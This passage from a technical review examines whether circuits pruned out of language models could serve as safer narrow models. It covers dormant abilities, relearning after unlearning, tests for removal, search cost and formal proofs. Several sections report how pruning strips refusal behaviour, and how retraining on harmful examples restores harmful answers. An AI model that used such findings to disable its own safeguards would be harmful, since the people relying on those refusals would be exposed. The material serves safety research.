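uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts such a comparison needs. Suppose developers want a limit that the circuit's divergence from the model stays within on 95% of prompts. If they test 1,282 random prompts and take the 96th percentile of the results, that value is a valid limit with 95% probability. For a limit that covers 99.9% of prompts, with 99.9% confidence and a smaller margin, they need about 31,000.

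This guarantee applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test. A developer whose product has a fixed input form could enforce this by rejecting inputs that do not fit it. If users can type anything, testing on template sentences cannot provide such a guarantee, no matter how many are tested.

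## Which abilities are lost and which survive the cut

A developer who can't predict what users will type could still limit the harm by making sure that the circuit has few abilities to misuse. For any ability of the full model, a cut can have one of four outcomes:

- A wanted ability survives.
- A wanted ability disappears or becomes too weak to use.
- An unwanted ability disappears, so the new model would have to learn it from scratch.
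- An unwanted ability becomes dormant. The circuit no longer shows it, but enough of the mechanism remains for brief training or an unusual prompt to bring it back.

An unwanted ability may also keep working openly, but ordinary tests should find it. These tests can't distinguish the last two outcomes, because the circuit fails at the unwanted task in both cases.

In a masked model, unwanted abilities are dormant at best, because lifting the mask restores them all without any training.

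### Two skills in one small network

Michaud and colleagues studied this problem with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a group of bits (ones and zeros) contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input starts with control bits that select groups among the bits that follow. If only the first control bit is on, the network has to give the parity of group 1. If the first three are on, it has to give the combined parity of groups 1, 2 and 3. If those groups are 101, 100 and 110, they contain five ones in total, so the answer is "odd".

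The first experiment by Michaud and colleagues gives a reason to start from a general model. The hardest version of their parity task combined four groups of four bits. None of the 40 networks trained on this version alone learned it within two billion examples. When training also included the four single-group tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned it, most of them within 200 million examples. The network probably learns the parity of each group first and then only has to combine the four results. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that many narrow systems don't need broad training. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to learn from a large collection of text.

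In the next experiment, each network learned two families of skills. One family used groups 1 to 3, separately and combined, and the other used groups 4 to 6 in the same way. The researchers wanted to keep the combined skill for groups 1 to 3 and lose the one for groups 4 to 6. They gave each neuron g a score based on the wanted skill alone:

score(g) = | average loss with g − average loss without g |

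They then deleted neurons, lowest score first. Accuracy on the wanted skill soon fell, but 1,000 steps of recovery training could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. The training often partly restored the unwanted skill too, even when they had pruned as far as they could without losing the wanted one. A thousand steps are too few to learn either combined skill from scratch, so some of the old mechanism must have survived.

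The result depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Across five seeds and five network widths, some networks permanently lost the unwanted skill and others did not. Ordinary training does not push a network to put different skills in different neurons, and some neurons scored high for both families. A developer who starts from an existing language model has only one training run, and can't tell from the wanted task whether the skills are separate.

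### A penalty that empties unneeded neurons

Michaud and colleagues got a cleaner separation by training the network further before pruning it. They trained only on the wanted skill and added a group-lasso penalty to the loss:

total loss = L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

L is the ordinary loss on the wanted skill, θᵢ is a weight, and each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. The square root gives the length of the group, so a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum. λ, here 0.001, sets the strength of the penalty.

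The square root matters most when a neuron is already weak. Shrinking a neuron's length from 0.1 to zero would reduce a penalty on squared weights by only 0.01, so that penalty would do little to remove the neuron entirely. The same change reduces the group lasso penalty by 0.1. The group lasso's pull towards zero stays equally strong as the neuron shrinks, so neurons that don't help with the wanted skill tend to reach zero.

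After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. This suggests that the extra training erased most of the unwanted skill and that pruning then removed neurons that already contributed almost nothing. The networks without the penalty had only 1,000 extra steps, so some of the difference may come from the longer training.

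### Handwritten digits and Python code

The next two experiments used more natural data. In the first, Michaud and colleagues started with a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy and made smaller networks that only had to recognise even digits. They compared pruning, distillation and training a small network from scratch, and required 97% accuracy from each. Pruning needed fewer examples for a given network size. It also produced smaller networks, since the other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Often the best approach was to prune the network quickly to its final size and then retrain it without a penalty.

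In the second experiment, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in predicting Python code. They removed MLP neurons and whole dimensions of the residual stream, then retrained the model on Python files. For a given size and amount of data, this gave a lower loss than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The group lasso made the model easier to prune, but simple pruning followed by recovery training was more efficient. They call the comparison tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

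After recovery training, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those with the lowest scores for Python, although the targeted cut was better at first. In one comparison, the model with the targeted cut took 5,365 steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3. At the same step, the randomly cut model had a loss of 1.301.

Poor scores may partly explain this result. To save computation, the researchers estimated the scores from gradients, as EAP does. The estimates matched the true effects fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for residual stream dimensions (0.05). Even so, the result weakens the case for narrow models made this way. If a random selection of parts can relearn Python equally well, the selected parts are not a distinct "Python circuit", and there is little reason to expect that the deleted parts held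 the model's other abilities.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the digit networks or the Llama models outside the narrow task, so it is unknown whether the even-digit networks could quickly relearn to recognise odd digits, or whether the Python models could still answer questions about biology. The experiments support pruning as an efficient way to make a specialised model, but provide no evidence that the resulting model is safer. Robust removal of an unwanted skill has been shown only in the parity networks.

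### A score of zero after the cut

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) measured several abilities in four small chat models after deleting whole layers, and then retrained the models. They deleted the layers that changed their input least, rather than layers irrelevant to a particular task. Mathematical problem solving and function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to another program) collapsed in all four models. The table gives each score as a percentage of the full model's score. The longer retraining used 4.48 million tokens.

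| Model | Function calling, after cut | Function calling, 1M tokens of retraining | Mathematics, after cut | Mathematics, 1M tokens | Mathematics, 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 88% | 7% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 54% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 93% | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4% | 97% | 2% | 21% | 37% |

Retraining on a million tokens took only a few hundred updates. If someone had wanted to remove function calling from the Llama model, a score of zero after the cut would have looked like success. Many of the failures were in formatting, as only 6% of the pruned model's answers were readable as function calls. However, the retraining data included examples of function calling, and Dhoka and colleagues did not train a comparison model that had never learned function calling, so we can't tell how much of the ability was dormant and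 how much was new.

Mathematical ability recovered much more slowly. In two of the models, it seemed almost unrecoverable in trials with up to 300,000 tokens, but it continued to improve with longer training. An engineer who needs an ability of this kind may therefore have to plan for far more recovery training than they would expect from a short trial.

### Losing the ability to refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. The prompts that define a narrow task rarely include such requests, so a circuit search will tend to discard the parts that produce refusals. This would be harmless if the cut also removed the knowledge needed to answer those requests, but in the worst case the circuit keeps that knowledge without the refusals.

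In the study by Dhoka and colleagues, the four models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. The full Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on data that included examples of refusal restored both kinds of refusal. When the data contained no such examples, the retrained model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Recovery training on a narrow task is therefore unlikely to restore refusals by itself.

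A model that stops refusing dangerous questions may give useful answers or produce incoherent text. Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers were harmful, but *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates real refusals from incoherent text and from coherent harmful answers. In its tests on models that read both images and text, refusal deteriorated sharply as pruning rose from 30% to 50% of the weights. Storing the weights less precisely preserved refusals better than pruning and produced far less incoherent text.

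Researchers disagree about how concentrated the refusal mechanism is. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) found that removing just over 1% of the units in two Llama chat models disabled most of their safeguards, while average scores on ordinary tests fell by less than four points. In the vision-language models, removing 30 components that seemed critical for safety left the refusal rate at 32.5%, and removing random components left it at 32.6%. Those models had already lost half their weights, which may have hidden a difference. Either way, a developer has to test refusal directly, since ordinary test scores can stay high after a model loses it.

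Pruning can also take refusal into account. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, modified a method called Probe Pruning, which chooses which parts of the model to use for each batch of prompts. Their version works as follows:

1. It passes a small sample of the input through part of the model.
2. It compares the resulting activations with stored records from harmful and harmless prompts.
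3. If they look more like the harmful ones, it protects the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, since these may include the parts that produce refusals.
4. It fills the remaining places with the channels that ordinary Probe Pruning rates highest.

After the new method pruned 30% of Llama-2-7B-chat, the model refused 57% of the test prompts, compared with 38% after ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% after random pruning. The new method also did best on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, although its refusal rate on Gemma was only 13% higher than ordinary Probe Pruning's. For Qwen, the share of prompts the pruned model wrongly accepted fell from 16.9% to 9.2%. Patel and colleagues treat the full model's behaviour as the standard, so these figures exclude any mistakes the full model already made.

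This method reduces computation, but it must keep all the weights available because the next batch may need different ones. Like a masked model, it cannot remove a dangerous ability. An engineer could apply the same principle to an extracted circuit by searching with prompts that include requests the model should refuse. The circuit would then have to keep enough of the model to recognise such requests, which would make it larger and less narrow.

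Pruning can also increase refusals if that is its aim. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that refusals on one set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2% after weights associated with unsafe answers were pruned. The pruned model still processed the unsafe prompts much as before, so pruning seems to have changed its responses rather than its knowledge.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this difference. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the model was prevented from refusing. The model could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Further training on harmful examples largely restored its ability to give harmful answers, although some of these answers had the right form but little useful content.

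When Orgad and colleagues kept only the weights they had identified and deleted the rest, the model collapsed, because producing a harmful answer also requires general language ability. They also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, but could not separate it from the model's other abilities. The knowledge that a narrow model should lack may therefore be harder to remove than a habit of answering certain requests.

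### Abilities that return

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned and then retrained models that label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They removed the half of the neurons most strongly associated with place names. In DistilBERT, a small model, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back at 0.915. Much of the removed neurons' function had moved to neurons in earlier layers, many of which had previously responded to related concepts.

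The speed of this recovery is less striking given that the original model needed only three passes through the same data to learn the task. But the ability's new location matters for extracted circuits, because deleting weights prevents anyone from retraining them but doesn't stop the remaining weights from taking over their function.

Most recent evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data or abilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's behaviour can be misleading. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both languages. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained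 from random weights to imitate the English-only one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared with models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Lee and colleagues then tried the procedure without a perfect model to imitate. They applied a standard unlearning method to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Distillation copies the unlearned model's behavior, and a dormant ability has little effect on that behavior.

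Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old weights is removed, from none at 0 to all at 1. A higher α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained without the unwanted data, and used 60–80% as much computation.

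On a two-billion-parameter model, the method also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about five points. Other methods balanced resistance to relearning and usefulness similarly on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used a tiny fraction of the original amount of text.

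Pruning was more efficient than distillation in the experiments of Michaud and colleagues because it reuses trained weights, but those weights can also carry dormant abilities. A distilled student that starts from random weights takes more compute to train but learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal. An engineer could combine the two by extracting a circuit and then distilling it into a new network, using only prompts for the wanted task.

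Recovery training on the wanted task could accidentally revive an unwanted ability in a pruned model, even if the data is harmless. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in image classifiers that had been made to forget a set of unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Their accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%, the same as for a classifier that had never seen them. After further training on other pictures only, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while the classifier that had never seen them stayed at 50%.

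Siddiqui and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original resisted relearning better. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that which weights change matters more. Their method deletes weights whose inputs are strong on the text to be forgotten and weak on other text. An update to a weight is proportional to its input, so training on other text can hardly change these weights.

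The test used a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned facts about fictional authors. The table shows how much of the text it was meant to forget each model could still reproduce, so lower is better. The figures after retraining are averages over three kinds of data: other text, the text meant to be forgotten, and both.

| Method | Forgotten text, before retraining | Forgotten text, after retraining | General usefulness, after retraining |
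|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.591 |
| Disrupting internal signals (RMU) | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.594 |
| Pruning neurons | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.513 |
| Pruning weights, sparing those other text needs | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.517 |
| Pruning weights, without that protection | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.444 |

RMU looked better than neuron pruning until retraining brought back much of the text. The most aggressively pruned model came close to the one that had never learned the facts, but it was also the least useful in the table. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the same aggressive pruning lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.3% to 42.9%. Retraining on other text did not raise the accuracy again, but it was still well above the 25% that guessing would give.

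Targeted pruning can make an ability harder to recover, but Chen and colleagues chose which weights to prune using examples of what the model should forget. A circuit search uses only examples of what the model should keep, and nobody can supply examples of every other ability a general model has.

### How to test whether an ability is gone

Since a failed prompt can't distinguish a missing ability from a dormant one, the test has to compare how fast models learn. Siddiqui and colleagues state the standard for unlearning, which in simplified notation is

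accuracy(U after training on D) ≤ accuracy(N after training on D)

U is the model after the removal, N is a model that never learned the ability, and D is the retraining data. Both accuracies are measured on examples of the unwanted ability that are not in D.

Suppose an extracted circuit and a comparison model both score 0% on an unwanted task. If the circuit scores 80% after 100 training steps and the comparison model scores only 20%, the ability was dormant in the circuit. If both score 20%, this test provides no evidence that any of the ability survived.

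The comparison model should match the circuit in size and wanted abilities. A network with random weights would be a poor choice, because a circuit that already handles English will learn almost any English task faster than that network, even a task the full model never knew. The English-only model in Lee and colleagues' experiments met this requirement.

Testing with one kind of retraining is not enough to show that an ability is gone. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses three ways to recover knowledge: giving hints in the prompt, retraining on data similar to the forgotten data, and retraining on different but related data. For a circuit, developers should also test retraining on the wanted task alone, since they may retrain it that way anyway. Lee and colleagues also varied the learning rate and reported the result of the most successful attempt,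 which is the right figure for a safety test.

Even then, a failed attempt to restore an ability doesn't prove that it is gone. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that retraining on 20% of the forgotten images raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%. That is encouraging, but *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes image classifiers that resisted ordinary retraining even though their internal signals still grouped the forgotten images together. A targeted attack could exploit that grouping.

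For a circuit taken from a large model, the main obstacle is getting a comparison model that never had the unwanted ability, since training one could cost as much as training the original. A new network, or student, distilled from the circuit might be a cheaper substitute, because the distilled networks in Lee and colleagues' experiments relearned the ability at about the same rate as such a model. If the circuit relearned much faster than its student, and the student did the wanted task well enough, the student would be the better model to deploy.

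## Practical barriers: task breadth, search cost and proof

Models in use in late 2026 write reports and whole programs, and many work as agents, which take a series of actions with software tools. Most published circuits cover a much narrower task, choosing one next word in a sentence built from a template. In the four tasks Senthil Kumar used to test circuit condensation, which are typical, the model passes if, at one position, it scores the right word higher than a few alternatives, such as the other form of a verb. Each prompt also needs a corrupted partner that lines up with it token by token.

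A partner prompt that matches the original token by token but calls for a different output is easy to write for "Mary and John went to the store". It is much harder to write for a request to summarise a contract, because the second contract would have to match the first in this way and still need a different summary. A summary also has no single token position at which it is right or wrong.

Small differences between a circuit and the full model are more likely to matter in long answers. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of prompts. If a circuit independently matched each token of a 100-token answer at that rate, it would reproduce the whole answer only about 3% of the time (0.965¹⁰⁰). Many of the differences would be harmless, but after the first one, the circuit would be continuing text that the full model did not generate.

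*Query Circuits* (2025) finds a separate circuit for each prompt, which lets it handle prompts that don't follow a template, such as multiple-choice questions about astronomy. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the total, averaged 0.4 on the paper's measure of faithfulness. The search took 25 to 132 seconds per prompt, depending on the settings. It also needs the full model, so these circuits can help explain the model's answers but can't replace it.

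### A preference for Python

A coding model asked to "sort a list" without being told which language to use will usually write Python. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a small group of components produces this preference. The study tested five base models, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, on three other languages (Rust, C# and PHP), for 15 combinations. It also tested an instruction-tuned version of each model.

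Their prompts show a short function and then a tag that names a language, so the next token has to open a function in that language. The score is the probability of tokens typical of the other language minus the probability of tokens typical of Python. The search had three steps:

1. They applied mean ablation to each attention head and MLP layer in turn and kept the 40 whose ablation lowered the score most.
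2. They copied the activations of these 40 components from a run on, say, a Rust prompt into a run on the matching Python prompt, and measured how far the score moved.
3. They built up a smaller group, adding the most effective components first, until it reached 90% of the effect of all 40.

In four of the 15 combinations, no smaller group reached 90%, and in a fifth combination the search needed 39 of the 40 components. In the instruction-tuned models, the search started with 12 candidates and needed all 12 in nine of 15 combinations. But in four combinations of the base models, a single component was enough.

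The 90% is a share of the candidates' effect, which may be only a small part of the full model's preference. A search that adds components in a fixed order can also miss a smaller group that works. Even the compact circuits often compared poorly with random groups of the same size. With 40 candidates, only six of the 15 circuits from base models moved the score towards the other language significantly more than the random groups did. With 12, only one did. Kumar and colleagues conclude that whether a behaviour looks localised depends partly on how many components the search may keep.

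The result also depended on the templates. On the template prompts, the average score differed by about 1.6 between the two languages, out of a possible 2. On pairs of real programs, the difference was at most 0.012. The templates require a choice of language at a known position, whereas the researchers scored the real programs at positions that did not require that choice. At most positions in a real program, the model has to do something other than choose a language, and a deployed circuit would have to do that too.

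### Circuits for many tasks

An engineer building a product from circuits for many tasks could merge them into one model or keep them separate and send each request to the right one. Separate circuits need a router to identify the task, and the router would itself have to interpret a wide range of requests. It might also have to switch circuits mid-answer, since even two consecutive predictions can use circuits that share no edges.

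The size of a merged model depends on how much the circuits overlap. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this overlap in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. The tasks included addition, IOI and school science questions. For each prompt, they used EAP-IG to select the most important 10% of heads and MLP layers. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

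On average, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components. If each circuit had 100 components, about 72 would be in both, so adding the second task would require only about 28 more.

The same overlap weakens the safety case. When Li and Subramani zeroed a task's own circuit, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than when they zeroed the circuits of other tasks. A circuit for addition seems to contain much of what the model needs for science questions. This suggests that choosing whole heads and MLP layers is too crude a way to separate abilities, though it does not prove that the addition circuit could answer science questions by itself.

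These figures also depend on the search method. When Li and Subramani scored components with relevance patching instead of EAP-IG, the resulting circuits shared only 23% of their combined components with the EAP-IG circuits for the same tasks, which is less than two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared with each other.

Individual neurons gave almost the opposite result. Circuits made of neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks, and zeroing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than zeroing another task's neurons did. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the neurons important for a typical prompt. An extracted model would probably need many more neurons to handle every prompt, which could bring back some of the overlap between tasks.

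For three tasks in GPT-2 Small, it is possible to work out roughly how large a merged circuit would be. Another version of the paper on multi-level masks, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), lists how many heads each circuit keeps in every layer:

| Task | Attention heads kept | MLP layers kept |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 12 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 37 | 3 |
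| Greater-Than | 28 | 5 |
| All three together | 62–67 | 12 |

The last row gives a range because the paper does not list which heads within a layer the circuits share. Three simple tasks require over 40% of the 144 heads and part of every MLP layer. These circuits ran with signals from a corrupted prompt, so a merged model without those signals might need more components.

Condensed circuits are harder to merge. When Senthil Kumar condensed one behaviour, the circuits for the other three stayed about as large as before. Each condensed circuit also has its own adapter, so any two come from models with different weights, and an engineer can't combine them just by keeping the edges of both. To be combined, the tasks would have to share one adapter from the start.

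### How the search grows

Senthil Kumar's graphs treat each head and each MLP layer as one component. Every attention layer and every MLP layer can read the outputs of all the components before it. For a model with L layers and H heads in each layer, this gives

edges = (H + 1)L² + (H + 2)L + 1

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 13 × 144 + 14 × 12 + 1 = 2,041 edges. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so it has 43,993 edges, about 22 times as many. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of edges.

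A finer graph gives each head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Méloux and colleagues report 32,491 edges in such a graph for GPT-2 Small, and *Query Circuits* reports 1,592,881 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At the neuron level, Haider and colleagues count 2.3 million connections between the two halves of a single MLP layer in GPT-2 Small.

Testing edges one at a time soon becomes slow. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, ACDC took 3.4 to 5.9 hours per run on the two smallest graphs, the larger of which has 3,537 edges. Even if each test took no longer in a bigger model, a run on Qwen3-4B would take roughly two days or more.

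Gradient-based methods are much faster. In GPT-2 Medium, *Discursive Circuits* (2025) used EAP to find circuits for the logical relations between pieces of text, and each circuit took about one minute on a single GPU. The main constraint was memory, because EAP stores the whole model's internal signals. Haider and colleagues report that EAP needed about 73 gigabytes for GPT-2 Small, whose weights take up half a gigabyte. Their own method, which learns masks for components instead of edges, needed about six gigabytes.

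A company could feasibly run the search on models of a few billion parameters. Condensation took 20 minutes for the fastest task in GPT-2 Small and 17.5 hours for the slowest in Qwen3-4B. At the slower rate, a hundred tasks would take 73 days on one GPU, or less than a day on a hundred GPUs. The largest models would need far more compute. Finding each circuit in the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama required 32 GPUs.

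### What greedy search gives up

More computing power may not be enough to find the smallest circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the problem of finding a circuit that has at most a given number of neurons and gives the same output as the full network on one given input, for networks made only of MLP layers.

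They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. The problem stays hard in shallow networks. If some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true, no efficient method can always find a circuit close to the smallest size.

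These results cover the worst case. A trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. A product also doesn't need the smallest possible circuit. The results matter more for the safety case, because any superfluous part left in the circuit could support an unwanted ability.

ACDC and similar methods avoid the hard problem by removing one part at a time and never revisiting earlier decisions. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are suited to finding what they call quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits do the task and contain at least one part whose removal would break them, but all their other parts may be superfluous.

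Finding a circuit of this kind is easy. Suppose an engineer lists the 156 components of GPT-2 Small in any order and removes them one after another. The model works with every component in place and fails with none, so some single removal must break it. The engineer can find such a removal in about eight tests by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch.

A more patient search can keep going until no single part can be removed, but the result may still be larger than necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two input bits, x₁ and x₂. One part of a circuit outputs x₂, and two others both output x₁. The circuit combines them with "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

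x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂

The two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing only one gives the wrong answer, and the search keeps both. But removing both together would leave the answer unchanged, and the first part alone would be enough.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Hadad and colleagues also developed a way to find circuits with mathematical guarantees. An ordinary test compares a circuit with the full network on a finite list of inputs. Their first guarantee covers every input in a continuous region around each of these:

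‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of a chosen input

C(z) is the circuit's output with everything outside it fixed at constant values, here zeros, and M(z) is the full network's output. The double bars denote the distance between the two outputs, and δ is the largest gap the researchers accept. If the inputs are images, the region includes every slight change to the pixels.

The second guarantee keeps the input fixed and covers every set of replacement signals that the parts outside the circuit could produce on any input in a region. A circuit with this guarantee does not depend on a lucky choice of zeros, averages or signals from another prompt. This is valuable for an explanation, but an extracted circuit always runs with the same constants, so the first guarantee matters more for deployment.

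To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a program called a verifier to compute an upper limit on the gap between the two outputs. A verifier works with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier carries such ranges through the network to the output. These ranges can be wider than the true ones, so the verifier may fail to prove a true claim.

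The search works like ACDC, except that a part goes only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee. The researchers tested this on small image-recognition networks, with neurons as the parts for handwritten digits and groups of neurons called filters for the other images. They found 100 circuits for each set of images, each from a different batch, and compared them with circuits from the same search using ordinary tests:

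| Images | Average size, ordinary test | Average size, with proof | Ordinary circuits that meet the guarantee | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

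The ordinary search took less than a second on average. Its circuits were only slightly smaller than those from the search with proofs, yet most could exceed the permitted gap after a small change to the image. For the second guarantee, 33–63% of the circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages passed. The search with proofs took up to 90 minutes on average for this guarantee.

Requiring both guarantees together also helps with the problem of cancelling parts. If the range of permitted replacement signals is wide enough to include the signals each part would really produce, adding a part to a valid circuit can't break it, because the circuit already works with that part's real signal. Under this condition, a single pass of greedy search finds a circuit that stops being valid if any group of parts is removed, though a different circuit might still be smaller.

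To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues first find small groups of parts from which every valid circuit must include at least one part. Suppose these groups are {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}. A valid circuit then needs at least two parts, and B and D are the only pair that includes a part from every group. If the verifier confirms that B and D work, no smaller circuit exists. The researchers considered only groups of up to three parts, and in some runs this was enough to show that the greedy circuit was already as small as possible.

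None of this proves that a circuit is safe. The guarantee compares the circuit with the full network, so if the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the circuit may do the same. The guarantee also covers only images close to the chosen ones and, like a high faithfulness score, does not limit what else the circuit can do.

The regions are also a poor fit for language. A slightly altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but a slight change to the numbers that encode a word usually gives numbers that don't encode any word. A proof about such changes would not cover a reworded request. For a template with a limited set of names and objects, an engineer could get a complete guarantee by running the circuit on every possible sentence.

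A more useful proof for safety would show that no permitted input makes the circuit produce a forbidden output, without involving the full model. Verifiers can already check this kind of property, and a small circuit would be easier to check. But someone has to define the forbidden outputs, which is much easier for a network that picks one of ten labels than for one that writes text. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

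### Small models trained for the job

People usually get a specialised model by training a small one or fine-tuning an existing one. Anyone who can search for a circuit usually has most of what they need to do this, because the prompts and correct answers used in the search can also serve as training data. Senthil Kumar used 5,000 examples for each combination of task and model, and the program that generated them could have produced more.

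A fine-tuned small model can write long answers, runs on standard software and needs no corrupted prompts. But it may keep much of what it learned before fine-tuning, so it is not necessarily narrow. A model trained from scratch on data for one task is more likely to lack other abilities, because it was never trained on anything else. Some tasks are hard to learn in isolation, however, as the parity experiments showed, and for these tasks pruning a larger model can take less data.

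An engineer could combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a small model first and then cutting away what the task does not need. Senthil Kumar found that ordinary fine-tuning on a task roughly halved the size of the circuit that EAP-IG then found for it, although condensed circuits were still 4.7 times smaller on average.

None of the experiments described so far put an extracted circuit into a product. The models that García-Carrasco and colleagues cut out of GPT-2 Small came closest. They ran on their own, but only on prompts from the researchers' templates. The lack of deployed circuits is weak evidence that deployment is impossible, since most researchers look for circuits to explain models rather than replace them.

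Extracted circuits would most plausibly be used first for tasks with short, fixed-format inputs and one-word answers, such as sorting customer messages into categories. A developer can train a small classifier for such a task in an afternoon, so an extracted circuit would have to compete with that.
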